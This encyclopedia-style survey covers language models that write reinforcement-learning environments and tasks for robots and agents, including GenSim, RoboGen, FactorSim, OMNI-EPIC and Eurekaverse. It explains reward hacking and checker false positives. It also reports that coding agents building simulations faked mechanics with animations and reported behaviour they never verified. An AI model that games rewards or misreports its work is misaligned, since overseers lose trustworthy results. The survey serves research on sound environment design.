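# Language models that write training environments and tasks for AI agents

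## What a machine-written training environment is

In machine learning, a training environment is a program that takes the actions of a software agent and returns what the agent observes next, usually with a numerical reward. Robots train in simulated rooms, game-playing agents in game levels, and language models in copies of code repositories, websites and spreadsheets. People used to write these programs themselves, but since 2023 researchers have given more and more of the work to large language models. In *GenSim* (2023), an early example, a language model writes the code for table-top tasks for a robot arm. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and start-ups for the research group Epoch AI, describe making environments and tasks as a key bottleneck in improving language models.

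These environments are used for reinforcement learning. An agent tries actions without being shown the correct ones, and the environment returns rewards. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

### One small environment

Suppose that a wheeled robot must push a box onto a plate. The whole environment fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

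```
description: "Push the box onto the plate."

reset():
    place robot, box and plate at random on the floor
    time = 0
    return camera image

step(action):
    old = distance from box to plate
    turn the wheels as action directs; simulate 0.1 seconds
    new = distance from box to plate
    time = time + 1
    reward     = old - new
    terminated = success() or robot has tipped over
    truncated  = (time == 500)
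    return camera image, reward, terminated, truncated

success():
    return box lies within the plate's rim and is at rest
```

Each attempt, or episode, starts with a call to `reset` and continues with calls to `step`. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes this pattern for an open-source library of the same name, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives it as the standard interface.

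`step` returns two values that can end an episode, termination and truncation. Termination depends on the state of the world, such as the box being in place or the robot having tipped over. Truncation means only that time ran out. The difference matters because many training algorithms estimate how much reward still lies ahead. They set that amount to zero after termination, but after truncation they use an estimate, as though the episode had continued. Towers and colleagues give the example of a racing car. If the episode terminates at the finishing line, the car loses nothing by crossing it on course for a crash. Truncating the episode there instead favours driving that could have continued.

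A task is a goal within an environment. It consists of a description, a starting state and a checker, which determines whether the agent has succeeded. Here the checker is the function `success`. The same room could hold many other tasks, such as pushing the box into a corner. In environments for language models, the checker may be a set of software tests or a second model with a marking scheme. Barber and Denain report that one imitation spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment more often contains just one. They also report that people in the industry use the words "environment" and "task" loosely.

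### Reward function and checker

The reward function and the checker look alike but do different jobs. If the robot earned a reward only for success, a robot moving at random would almost never earn one, and training would have nothing to build on. So the reward function rewards progress along the way, which researchers call reward shaping. In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes both functions. For the task "run forward", the checker tests whether the robot has passed a certain point, while the reward function rewards forward speed and cyclic joint movements that resemble running.

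Shaping can lead to reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In the box environment, pushing the box away from the plate loses as much reward as pushing it back earns, so the rewards of a round trip sum to zero. If the programmer replaces negative rewards with zero to avoid punishing the robot, the robot can push the box back and forth for all 500 steps and collect more reward than it would by finishing. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a real case in which a simulated arm that had to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one learned to flip the red brick over instead. According to a comment in the online discussion of that work, the arm earned a fixed shaping reward once the brick's bottom face was more than 3 cm up, and flipping the brick was the easy way to get it there.

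Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare the proxy reward an agent trains on with the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. A proxy is "unhackable" if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. This condition is very hard to meet because, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, use "reward hacking" in much the same sense, for a policy that raises its trained reward while the true objective falls.

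A separate checker can expose such behaviour, since the robot that shuffles its box about never satisfies `success`. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a suite of small test worlds on this principle, each with a performance function that the agent never sees. In much current training of language models, however, the checker's verdict is itself the reward, 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that training then maximises the probability of acceptance, whether or not the accepted answers are correct. As well as distorting measurement, a false positive (a checker accepting a failed attempt) therefore reinforces whatever behaviour produced it. In the box task, for example, a robot that drags the plate under the box satisfies `success`, although its instructions were to push the box.

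### The formal description

Researchers usually model an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, write it as the tuple ⟨A, O, S, T, I, R, γ⟩. In the box example its members are as follows:

- A, the actions: speeds for the wheels.
- O, the observations: camera images.
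- S, the states: the exact position and motion of everything in the room.
- T, the transition function, which gives the probabilities of the next state from the present state and action: the physics simulation.
- I, the inspection function, which turns a state into an observation: the camera.
- R, the reward function. Dennis and colleagues let it depend on the state alone; in the version that Towers and colleagues use it may also depend on the action and the next state, as the box reward does.
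- γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The agent seeks a policy π that maximizes the expected value of U(π) = Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. A machine-written task typically has a written description, a reward function R and a separate checker. Of these, the tuple includes only R, so the formalism does not require the three to agree.

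Dennis and colleagues describe a family of environments by adding a set Θ of free parameters, giving ⟨A, O, Θ, S, T, I, R, γ⟩. The transition function then depends on a choice θ from Θ as well as on state and action. Fixing θ gives one environment, often called a level in this literature. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) also lets the reward function and starting states vary with the level, since a generated program can change the goal as well as the surroundings.

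The definition allows θ to be many kinds of thing. It can be a single number, such as the weight of the box, or a layout of walls and obstacles. It can also be a program. *Environment Curriculum Generation via Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents Eurekaverse, a system in which θ is Python code that builds an obstacle course for a four-legged robot. θ can even be a whole application, such as an imitation of a holiday-rental site with its listings, prices and filters.

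*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), distinguishes symbolic environments, in which code or a physics engine computes the next state, from neural ones, in which a trained network predicts it. Such a network is called a world model. One example is Genie, which generates game environments. A world model of the box room may not have a variable for the box's position, so a checker like `success` may have nothing to read.

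### Choosing the next level

Once a family of levels exists, a person or a program must choose which of them the agent trains on. The simplest generator draws θ at random from ranges that a person has set, a method called domain randomisation. This method takes no account of what the agent can already do, unlike a curriculum, which is a sequence of tasks arranged so that each prepares the agent for later ones.

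*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* builds a curriculum by evolution. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) tested it on a simulated two-legged walker. Here θ is a short list of numbers for five features of the ground: stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and roughness. POET starts with flat ground. When a walker scores at least 200 on its course, POET may change that course's numbers at random to create new courses. It keeps a new course only if the walker scores between 50 and 300 there, which rules out courses that are too hard or too easy, and it favors courses unlike earlier ones. At intervals it also tries each walker on the other courses and moves it to any course where it outscores the current walker.

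Wang and colleagues then took three hard courses that POET had produced and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each with the same optimisation algorithm. The best scores in five runs were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, compared with 230 for a solved course. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the obstacles, because they lost 100 points if they fell.

A year later Dennis and colleagues gave the general problem the name unsupervised environment design: given a family of levels and a policy, produce automatically a distribution of levels that supports the policy's further learning. They pointed out a trap. A generator that simply seeks levels on which the agent does badly will build impossible ones, such as a maze with a walled-off goal. Their remedy was to seek high regret, the gap between the best achievable return on a level and the agent's own:

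regret(π, θ) = U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ), where π* is the best policy for level θ.

Regret is zero on an impossible level, where both terms are equally low, and on a mastered level, where both are equally high.

Since nobody knows π* in advance, their method, PAIRED, trains a second agent to stand in for it. A generator network proposes a level, and both agents attempt it several times. PAIRED estimates regret as the second agent's best return minus the first agent's average return. The generator and the second agent train to raise this estimate, while the first agent trains to lower it. If the second agent reaches a goal worth 1 point and the first averages 0.2, the generator receives a reward of 0.8. If neither agent ever reaches the goal, the generator receives 0. This gives the generator an incentive to build feasible tasks, meaning tasks that at least one sequence of allowed actions can complete.

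Later methods dropped the second agent and estimated regret from the first agent's record. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) checked two such estimates on 2,500 navigation levels, spread evenly from never solved to always solved. One showed no correlation with how much the agent could still learn from a level and a slight correlation with how often the agent already solved it. The other did only a little better, and its noise also moved mastered levels up the ranking. Much of the training went to levels the agent had already mastered.

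They turned instead to a simpler score, learnability:

learnability = p(1 − p), where p is the solve rate, the share of the current agent's attempts that the checker accepts.

The score is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. Rutherford and colleagues interpret p as the chance that an attempt brings a positive experience and 1 − p as the room left for improvement, which makes the product an expected improvement. The product is also the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. The score comes from *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023), which borrowed the idea from educational psychology that learners progress fastest on problems that are neither too hard nor too easy. The original formula was p(p* − p), where p* is the success probability of the best policy. It reduces to p(1 − p) when the best policy always succeeds.

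The same applies to language models. Barber and Denain explain that common training algorithms compare several attempts at one task and favour whatever the better attempts did, so a model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts pass or all fail. Several of their interviewees wanted models to solve a task at least 2 to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

Learnability is easy to compute but can be misleading. A solve rate of 0 can mean that the task is too hard for the current agent or that it is impossible. Small samples make the two harder to distinguish, since an agent that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. The solve rate also depends on the checker's accuracy. A checker that accepts half of all attempts at random gives an impossible task the highest possible learnability score. Mitsides and colleagues found that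 their agents ignored the goals of generated levels and collected the game's ordinary rewards, which made levels look too hard when the agents had not pursued their goals. The researchers added a bonus for reaching the goal, large enough to outweigh the other rewards.

Even a sound curriculum can teach the agent the wrong behavior because it changes how often the agent meets each situation, as *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) shows. For example, if one box in ten is heavy in real use but the curriculum supplies mostly heavy ones, a robot that cannot see which boxes are heavy may learn to push too hard.

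### What code adds

In both POET and PAIRED, a person decides which parameters an environment has, and the algorithm only chooses their values. POET can make a gap wider, for example, but it can't add a door if no parameter describes one. Jeff Clune, one of POET's authors, made this criticism himself in *AI-GAs* (2019). He proposed the term "Darwin Complete" for an encoding that can produce any possible learning environment. *Evolution through Large Models* (2022) argued that ordinary computer programs are a general and powerful encoding of this kind. From 2023 on, language models that could write working simulation code made it practical to search among programs.

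For Mitsides and colleagues, a level is a program that sets the world's rules and contents, including the formulas for combat damage, and generates a new map every episode. They contrast this with most earlier work, where a level was a random seed that fixed one layout under unchanging rules. In the box room, changing a parameter value makes the box heavier, while new code can add a door that the box must hold open, with a matching reward function and checker.

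The simulator still limits what the language model can create. OMNI-EPIC writes for a single physics engine, so Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that it is not yet Darwin Complete. When a language model writes each task afresh, the description, reward function and checker may also all be new, and any of them may be wrong. With a fixed list of parameters, one hand-written checker serves every level, and people can test it once.

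Researchers study such systems in several ways to answer different questions. If a robot learns the box task from a version written by a language model, that proves a model can write a task that a robot can learn. More evidence is needed to show that a hand-written task would have taught the robot less, or that the robot pushed the box and left the plate alone.

| Kind of study | Question it can answer |
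|---|---|
| Demonstration | Can a language model write environments that run and in which an agent learns? |
| Controlled comparison | With equal training, do machine-written tasks produce a better policy than random, fixed or hand-made ones? |
| Scaling experiment | Does the trained agent keep improving as the number of environments grows? |
| Audit | How often do checkers disagree with task descriptions, and in which direction? |
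| Training with known faults | What does a given error in a checker or environment do to the policy? |
| Measurement of task sets | How varied are the tasks, and which habits of the language model do they carry? |
| Theory | Under which assumptions does a task writer gain by exploiting its own reward? |
| Robot trial | Does a policy from simulation work on a physical machine? |
| Laboratory or supplier report | What do the builders of environments say they do, and who checks the result? |

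## Demonstrations of language models writing robot tasks as code

The earliest studies of machine-written robot tasks were demonstrations in which researchers prompted a language model to write tasks as code, ran the code in a simulator and counted how many tasks worked. Such a count shows that a model can write tasks that run and that some agent can complete, but not that the tasks match their descriptions or teach a robot more than hand-written ones do.

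### GenSim

*GenSim* builds on Ravens, a hand-written set of table-top tasks for a simulated arm with a suction gripper. Every move in Ravens consists of two gripper poses, one for picking up an object and one for putting it down, so a task needs only a short Python program. The program's `reset` function places objects on the table and then lists goals. Each goal specifies objects, their target poses, its share of the reward and, usually, an instruction in English.

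The pipeline creates a new task in five steps:

1. **Description.** GPT-4 receives a list of available objects, some good tasks, some bad tasks with reasons, and the names of all earlier tasks. It returns a name, a short description and the objects required. In exploratory mode, the prompt asks for a task unlike the existing ones. In goal-directed mode, a user names a target task, and the model writes that task or proposes simpler ones that lead up to it.
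2. **Retrieval.** The model looks through a library of earlier tasks and picks a few programs to use as references.
3. **Code.** With those programs in its prompt, the model writes the new task.
4. **Execution.** The simulator runs the program, and a scripted demonstrator tries to complete the task.
5. **Admission.** The pipeline shows GPT-4 the new task, its code and the current library. It asks three times in parallel whether the task is interesting enough to add and whether the code does what the description promises. The task enters the library only if the answers agree.

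The admission step can catch real faults. One proposed task was to move L-shaped blocks into new holes in a set colour order. In one answer the model rejected the task as a near copy of an existing one, and in another it noted that the code did not enforce the order.

The pipeline started with 10 human-written tasks and produced 120 more. The researchers then trained a policy by imitation learning, in which it learns to copy example behaviour instead of seeking reward. The scripted demonstrator supplied the examples, and the policy learned to use a camera image and an instruction to predict where to pick up an object and where to place it.

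To measure the quality of the generated code, *GenSim* uses three pass rates, each of which requires the one before:

- *Syntax-correct*: the code parses and the answer has the right format.
- *Runtime-verified*: the program runs in the simulator, without calling for objects that do not exist, for example.
- *Task completed*: the demonstrator carries out the task and earns the full reward.

Even the third rate does not check whether the English instruction matches the task. The demonstrator takes its moves from the program's list of goals, and the reward measures progress against the same list. Neither uses the instruction, so a task can pass all three tests while its instruction describes something else. *GenSim* acknowledges this problem. In one of its examples, the instructions tell the robot to put each coloured cylinder on the stand of the same colour, while the program rewards it for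 stacking as many cylinders as possible on one block.

A sample program in the paper's appendix has a similar fault, which the paper does not mention. The instruction is to build a pyramid in each zone with red, blue, green and yellow blocks in sequence from bottom to top. But the target poses put the red, blue and green blocks side by side at a height of 3 cm, with only the yellow block above them, at 8 cm. A policy that imitates these demonstrations learns a false meaning for "from bottom to top". People can catch some of these errors by watching videos of the demonstrations, but when three people checked generated tasks this way, the share they accepted ranged from 41% to 80%.

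Adding related generated tasks to the training data nevertheless improved performance on the original human-written tasks by over 50%, especially when the policy had only five demonstrations per task. Policies trained on generated tasks also succeeded about 40% of the time on simulated tasks they had not been trained on, and the paper reports gains on a physical arm after some training on real data. The generated tasks were about as learnable as the human-written ones, with policies trained on single tasks succeeding 75.8% of the time on a sample of generated tasks and 76.6% on human-written tasks.

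These results do not show that the model wrote better tasks than a person would have. Joint training on the machine-written tasks also gave the policy more data overall, and the researchers chose the added tasks for their similarity to the test tasks. When they compared sources of extra tasks, human-written tasks brought a similar improvement.

### RoboGen

GenSim could arrange only objects that Ravens already contained, and its robot could only pick, place and push. *RoboGen* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2023) gave the language model more of the work. It picks a random household object, such as a microwave, and gives a description of the object's moving parts to GPT-4, which proposes tasks that use the object. For the microwave, one task was to heat a bowl of soup by putting the bowl inside, closing the door and setting the timer.

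The system then builds a scene. For each object the task requires, it retrieves the ten closest matches from Objaverse, a library of over 800,000 three-dimensional models. A second model captions images of each candidate, and GPT-4 uses the captions to reject unsuitable ones. GPT-4 also chooses the objects' sizes, positions and starting states. For example, a window that the robot must close has to start open.

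GPT-4 then splits the task into sub-tasks and picks a learning method for each. Motion planning computes a collision-free path, for example to a door handle. Reinforcement learning suits sub-tasks that need sustained contact, such as turning an oven knob, and GPT-4 writes the reward function for these. For soft materials such as dough, the system can use trajectory optimisation, which adjusts a sequence of movements by following the gradient of an objective function. The system runs the chosen method eight times on each sub-task and starts the next sub-task from the end state with the highest reward.

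On average across 69 tasks, 77.4% of runs learned the skill. Allowing only reinforcement learning caused most attempts to fail completely on 12 tasks with hinged or sliding objects. The researchers also report that a set of 106 generated tasks was more varied than several hand-made benchmarks.

Wang, Xian and colleagues inspected 155 generated manipulation tasks by hand. They found 13 with faulty scenes, including a printer whose paper tray could not move, and 6 with faulty sub-tasks or reward functions. One of these 6 tasks was to fold a chair, but the reward function encouraged unfolding it because GPT-4 had misread the joint angles. Such an error is harder to notice than a crash, because training can run normally and the reward can rise while the robot learns the opposite skill. The inspection covered task definitions, and they say that verifying the learned skills at scale remained a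 challenge.

### FactorSim and a fourth pass rate

Long specifications caused a different problem. When a language model had to write a whole simulation from a paragraph of rules, it often ignored some of the rules or changed unrelated code. Sun, Harini and colleagues (2024), in *FACTORSIM*, reduced what the model sees at each step. They treat the simulation as a partially observable Markov decision process whose state s consists of separate variables s[1], …, s[n], such as the position of one puck or the score. The transition function is then a product of smaller functions:

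T(s′ | s, a) = ∏ᵢ Tᵢ(s′[i] | s[Zᵢ], a)

Here a is the action, s′ is the next state, and Zᵢ identifies the few variables that the i-th part depends on. The reward function is likewise a sum of parts, each of which depends on only some of the variables.

The model first turns the specification into a plan of several steps. At each step, it lists the relevant variables and adds new ones if necessary. A program then retrieves only the existing functions that involve those variables. Using these, the model writes up to three new functions to handle the player's input, the rules of the game and the drawing on screen. For example, if a step requires the red puck to reappear elsewhere when it hits the blue one, the model receives the positions of those two pucks and the code that moves the red one, but nothing about a green puck.

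Sun and colleagues tested this on eight simple video games, including Pong and Flappy Bird. They wrote tests that press keys and check whether the game state changes as the specification requires. GPT-4 with FactorSim passed an average of 64% of the tests across the games. GPT-4 passed 46% with a step-by-step plan and self-correction but without the selection of relevant state. This comparison isolates the effect of that selection better than a comparison with plain GPT-4, which passed 35%. A method in which GPT-4 agents wrote and ran their own tests passed 32%, which the researchers attribute to errors in the agents' tests.

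They then applied FactorSim to robot tasks from GenSim's benchmark. They found that "task completed" was an imperfect measure, since a task called "build a wheel" could count as complete when the blocks looked nothing like a wheel. They therefore added a human pass rate, the share of tasks they judged to match the prompt after inspecting them. The table gives their results for 12 assembly tasks.

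| Test | FactorSim | GenSim, single prompt | GenSim, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct syntax | 92% | 75% | 92% |
| Runs in the simulator | 58% | 8% | 42% |
| Demonstrator completes it | 33% | 0% | 8% |
| Matches the prompt | 25% | 0% | 0% |

The 25% figure represents only three tasks. FactorSim produced four tasks that the demonstrator could complete, but one of them, a bridge, did not match its prompt. The step-by-step version of GenSim produced one, a car, which also did not match its prompt. The completion test can also reject valid tasks. Sun and colleagues describe one, filling a container with balls, that often failed because the balls rolled out of the demonstrator's view. The human judgements have a weakness too, because the researchers were grading their own system against its rivals.

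### Pipelines of 2025 and 2026

These three systems relied mainly on GPT-4, so their failure rates describe models of 2023 and 2024. Later pipelines use stronger models and test more than whether the code runs. *GenSim2* (2024), an intermediate step, had a model that can interpret images generate and verify over 100 tasks with hinged and sliding objects, 50 of them with many stages. *V-CAGE* (2026) justifies such checks by criticising GenSim and RoboGen for "silent failures", in which the code runs without an error but the goal is not met, for example because an object slips from the gripper.

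*AnyTask* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed the order in which the language model writes the parts of a task. A person supplies only a family of tasks, such as pick-and-place, and details of the robot and its workspace. The model proposes a task and first writes its checker, `check_success`. With the checker in its prompt, it then writes the reset function, state description, reward function and a scripted policy. This makes the parts more likely to agree, although a mistake in the checker can spread to the others.

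AnyTask therefore uses a vision-language model as a second judge. The system runs the scripted policy many times in parallel, and the model watches the videos, decides whether each attempt succeeded and suggests corrections to the policy. The researchers compare its judgments with those of `check_success`, which inspects only the first and last states. In 2025, some models still had difficulty writing code that runs. With OpenAI's o1-mini, 64% of the programs ran, while 20% failed in the reset function and 16% in the checker.

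By late 2026, coding agents were writing the simulated physics as well as the tasks. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to build 25 simulations of physical work, including welding, wine pouring and chemical titration, with 200 environments in total. They found that prompting alone was not enough, because the agent sometimes replaced missing mechanics with animations, tuned parameters until the behaviour looked right, or reported behaviour it had never verified.

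They addressed this with a loop of creation and audit. One agent builds a simulation and gathers evidence for it, such as videos and physical measurements. Four other agents read the code, repeat the experiments and report faults, and one of them tries to break the physics with legal robot actions. The builder then makes repairs, and the loop runs three times. Each task goes through a similar loop with six auditors. They look for false positives, such as accepting a cup placed over a ball when the task was to put the ball in the cup, and false negatives, such as rejecting a ball in the cup because it isn't at the exact centre. This is much more scrutiny than GenSim's three votes, but the builder and all the auditors are copies of the same model, so they may miss the same faults.

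Aggarwal and Welleck also relaxed the test of whether a task can be solved. GenSim accepted a task only after a demonstrator had completed it. In Aggarwal and Welleck's system, the agent that creates the task only has to show that each required interaction is physically possible, and it may use "phantom" forces to do so. In the test for a task that involves copying a drawing of the Golden Gate Bridge onto a whiteboard, the robot's hand holds the marker while phantom forces pull off the cap and press the marker along all 34 strokes.

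The researchers chose this rule because they wanted tasks that current models cannot solve. None of the three models they tested completed any of the 25 test tasks, and the best average reward was 0.06 out of 1. On 25 easier tasks, the best model succeeded 32% of the time. Some of the test tasks may be impossible as a whole, even if each of their parts is possible. The partial rewards suggest that models can make some progress on others, but the strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, earned no reward on 16 of the 25.

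Other recent pipelines take their tasks from the physical world instead of asking a model to invent them. *DemoFoundry* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a photograph of a scene and a person's instruction. An agent running GPT-6 Astra rebuilds the scene in a simulator and writes a program that controls the robot. The system runs this program with the objects in many positions, keeps the successful runs and uses a video model to make them look real. The instruction fixes the goal, so the agent has less freedom to drift from it, but somebody must write an instruction for every task. The researchers tested the resulting policies on three tasks.

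In *RoboUniverse-10K*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the largest of these collections of manipulation tasks. They started from videos of real robots at work and removed near-duplicates. For each remaining video, a coding agent wrote an instruction, a simulated scene, a reference solution and a checker. This produced 10,807 environments, about a hundred times as many tasks as GenSim or RoboGen reported.

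The video provides a record of the intended task that does not depend on the generated code. GenSim had no such record. The video also shows that a real robot has done the task at least once. A separate agent compares the simulation with the video, confirms that the reference solution still works after a reset, and tests the checker on failed attempts and alternative valid solutions. It sends faulty environments back for repair. Human experts verified 500 environments, under 5% of the total, and Liu and colleagues set these aside as a benchmark.

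An agent that sees only camera images and joint readings can solve most of these 500 tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 85.8% of them with one attempt at each, and all four of the strongest models failed on only 26. The environments can also supply training data. Liu and colleagues recorded about 17,000 attempts by GPT-6 Astra and trained a much smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to imitate them. This raised the smaller model's success rate on the benchmark from 0.8% to 21.2%. About three quarters of the additional successes were on one-arm tasks, where the success rate rose from 2.0% to 40.5%. On two-arm tasks, it rose from 0% to 8.3%.

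The training tasks and the benchmark came from the same pipeline, so part of the improvement may reflect features they share. However, the trained model also completed some tasks in three other simulators, where the original model had failed. The smaller model was also copying a far stronger teacher model. To separate the effect of the environments from that of the teacher, the researchers would have to record the same teacher on hand-written tasks and train a second copy of the smaller model on those recordings.

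## Controlled comparisons of generators that adapt to the learner

GenSim and RoboGen generated tasks without information about how the trained robot was doing. In a closed loop, a generator writes tasks, an agent trains on them, and the system measures what the agent has learned and adds the results to the prompt for the next tasks. For example, the next bridge can be wider if the robot keeps falling off, or have gaps if it crosses every time.

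Researchers can also experiment on this kind of loop. They can remove one connection, for instance by leaving the measurements out of the prompt, train a second agent for just as long, and compare the two agents on tasks that neither trained on.

### OMNI-EPIC

A generator can keep producing learnable tasks indefinitely without producing anything worthwhile, for example by shifting a football goal slightly each time. OMNI, the predecessor of OMNI-EPIC, addressed this by asking a language model which tasks were interesting. Earlier systems had measured interestingness with explicit formulas, and optimising those formulas led to pathological results. A language model has at least been trained on a great deal of human writing about what is worth doing. OMNI could only pick tasks from a narrow, predefined range, whereas in OMNI-EPIC the model also writes the environments.

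The system keeps an archive with a description and a program for every task, including those the agent failed to learn. The archive starts with a few task descriptions. To propose a new task, the system picks an archived task at random, retrieves the tasks most similar to it and puts them in the language model's prompt. The model then describes a task that should be interesting and learnable for the agent. In one run, the agent had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, and the model proposed a bridge with both. Faldor and colleagues retrieve similar tasks so that new tasks can build on old ones in this way.

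A second prompt turns the description into Python code for the simulated world, the reward function, the conditions that end an episode and the checker. If the code doesn't compile, the model receives the error message and revises the code, up to five times. If it still doesn't compile, the system drops the task.

Once the code for a new task works, the system checks again whether the task is interesting. The first prompt had room for only part of the archive, so the new task may duplicate one that was left out. The system retrieves the archived tasks closest to the new one and asks a model whether the new task is interesting relative to them. Faldor and colleagues compare this to a researcher who has an idea and then checks the literature.

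An agent starts training only at this point. The agent is a simulated R2D2 robot that can move forwards or backwards, turn either way, jump or do nothing. It starts with the policy for the most similar task already learned, which for the combined bridge was the task with moving segments. If the checker marks training as failed, the model revises the environment, perhaps by changing the reward function or simplifying the world, and the robot trains again. After a fixed number of failures, the task enters the archive as failed, and later prompts can include it.

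Faldor and colleagues carried out five short runs with training. In the run they describe in detail, the agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and 1 more was rejected at the second judgement. These counts rely on checkers that the model wrote, which agreed with human raters 72.7% of the time. Some of the later tasks look like responses to failure. For example, after the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, new tasks with platforms left out the boxes. After it failed to cross terrain with obstacles, the next version had fewer obstacles. These sequences are consistent with the generator using the failures in its prompt, although a language model may also drop a box from a task by chance.

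The controlled part of the study compares the full system with two reduced versions, one without the archive and one without interestingness judgements, either in the prompt or afterwards. The full system did better than both on cell coverage, which measures how widely the tasks spread, and on ANNECS-OMNI, which counts tasks that are new, learned and interesting.

Neither measure records whether an agent became more capable. The researchers calculated cell coverage without training agents, assuming that every task would succeed. They ran each version three times and report p < 0.05 on a Mann–Whitney test. An exact test of three runs against three cannot give a value below 0.05, so that figure must come from an approximation or from pooled data. ANNECS-OMNI involves training, with five runs per version, but uses a language model to classify tasks as interesting or not. The comparison therefore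 uses a criterion that only the version with interestingness judgements was designed to meet.

OMNI-EPIC also trained a separate specialist for each task. Faldor and colleagues say that generalisation across tasks was not their focus and that they provide no evidence of it. Their results support the claim that the loop keeps producing varied tasks that some agent can learn. Researchers who want to know whether such tasks make one agent better at something else would need to train a single policy on them and evaluate it on a test the generator cannot access.

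### Eurekaverse

Eurekaverse meets both conditions. It trains one policy to guide a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, through obstacle courses, and tests the policy on 20 courses that the language model never received.

The model, GPT-4o, writes a function that takes a difficulty between 0 and 1 and builds a course 12 metres long and 4 metres wide. The function returns a grid of ground heights, one for every 5 cm square, and the positions of eight goals that the robot must reach in order. The prompt contains the robot's dimensions, a list of rules and one hand-written example, a row of platforms across a pit. A filter rejects courses with ground higher than 3 metres or goals that differ in height by more than 0.8 metres, twice the robot's standing height. More than half of the generated courses passed. The usual faults were heights in the wrong units, positions outside the grid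 and references to missing functions or variables.

People wrote the reward function, and it stayed the same in every version of the experiment. It rewards the robot for keeping to the right heading and speed and penalises, among other things, steps too close to an edge. This prevented the model from making the kind of mistake that RoboGen's model made with the folding chair, where the reward encouraged the opposite of the task. The model still had some influence over what earned reward, because the goal positions it set determine the right heading.

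Liang and colleagues call their loop co-evolution. It works as follows:

1. The language model writes an initial stock of courses, and the system divides them among eight policies that can already walk.
2. Each policy trains separately on its own ten courses, for 2,000 training steps.
3. The system tests every policy on the union of all courses generated so far, including those on which the other policies trained, and selects the best.
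4. For each course in the winner's training set, the model receives the program, statistics on the terrain and figures from training, such as how many goals the robot reached. It writes a new version. The prompt asks for a harder course if the robot reached over 80% of the goals, an easier one if it reached under 20%, and otherwise different obstacles at the same difficulty. The system repeats this step eight times to produce eight new sets.
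5. The next eight policies start from the winner's parameters, except that each has a one-in-four chance of starting from the runner-up's instead.

Testing on the union matters because a policy could score well on its own courses if they were merely easy. It also limits the damage from bad courses, since a policy that trained on them will probably lose to one that did not. In rare cases the union test did not select the policy that was best on the held-out courses, so the runner-up also gets copies. A full run of five rounds takes about 24 hours on eight A6000 GPUs and costs about $15 in GPT-4o fees.

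The held-out courses include stairs, stepping stones, ramps, narrow passages and a balance beam, each at ten difficulties. The researchers measured how many goals the robot reached and repeated the experiments with three random seeds. On average, the final Eurekaverse policy reached nearly two more goals than a policy trained on human-designed courses from an earlier parkour study. The policy trained on human-designed courses learned faster at first but then levelled off. A policy trained among randomly placed boxes and ramps did not improve at all. One trained directly on the test courses did only slightly better than Eurekaverse. The advantage over human-designed courses also held on a physical robot.

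Five further versions show which parts of the loop contributed, and all of them did worse than the full system:

- **Initial Envs** trained for the same number of steps on the first round's courses only. The courses written later therefore added something that longer practice on the early ones did not.
- **Final Envs** used only the last round's courses. The language model had written these for a policy that already had the earlier skills, and a beginner learned less from them.
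- **Diversity Only** generated each course with the earlier ones in the prompt, to make the set as varied as possible, but supplied no information about the robot. Variety alone does not explain the gain.
- **No Feedback** kept the rounds but always asked for harder courses. It improved about as fast as the full system at first, and then its performance fell as the courses outgrew the robot.
- **LLM Example** trained on the hand-written example alone, so the model had done more than reproduce what people gave it.

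The No Feedback version comes closest to testing adaptation by itself, but it removes both the statistics and the rule that tells the model when to make a course easier. People wrote that rule, with thresholds of 80% and 20%. A version that kept the rule but withheld the detailed statistics would show whether the model's interpretation of the robot's difficulties adds anything.

### From game settings to game code

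Computer games allow far more runs than simulated robots do. *EnvGen* (Zala, Cho and colleagues, 2024) used Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with 22 achievements, many of which depend on earlier ones. To make an iron pickaxe, for instance, a player needs a table, a furnace, coal and iron, and must first make wood and stone pickaxes. GPT-4 filled in a template of settings, such as the terrain, the player's starting items and the chance of finding particular objects, but did not write any code.

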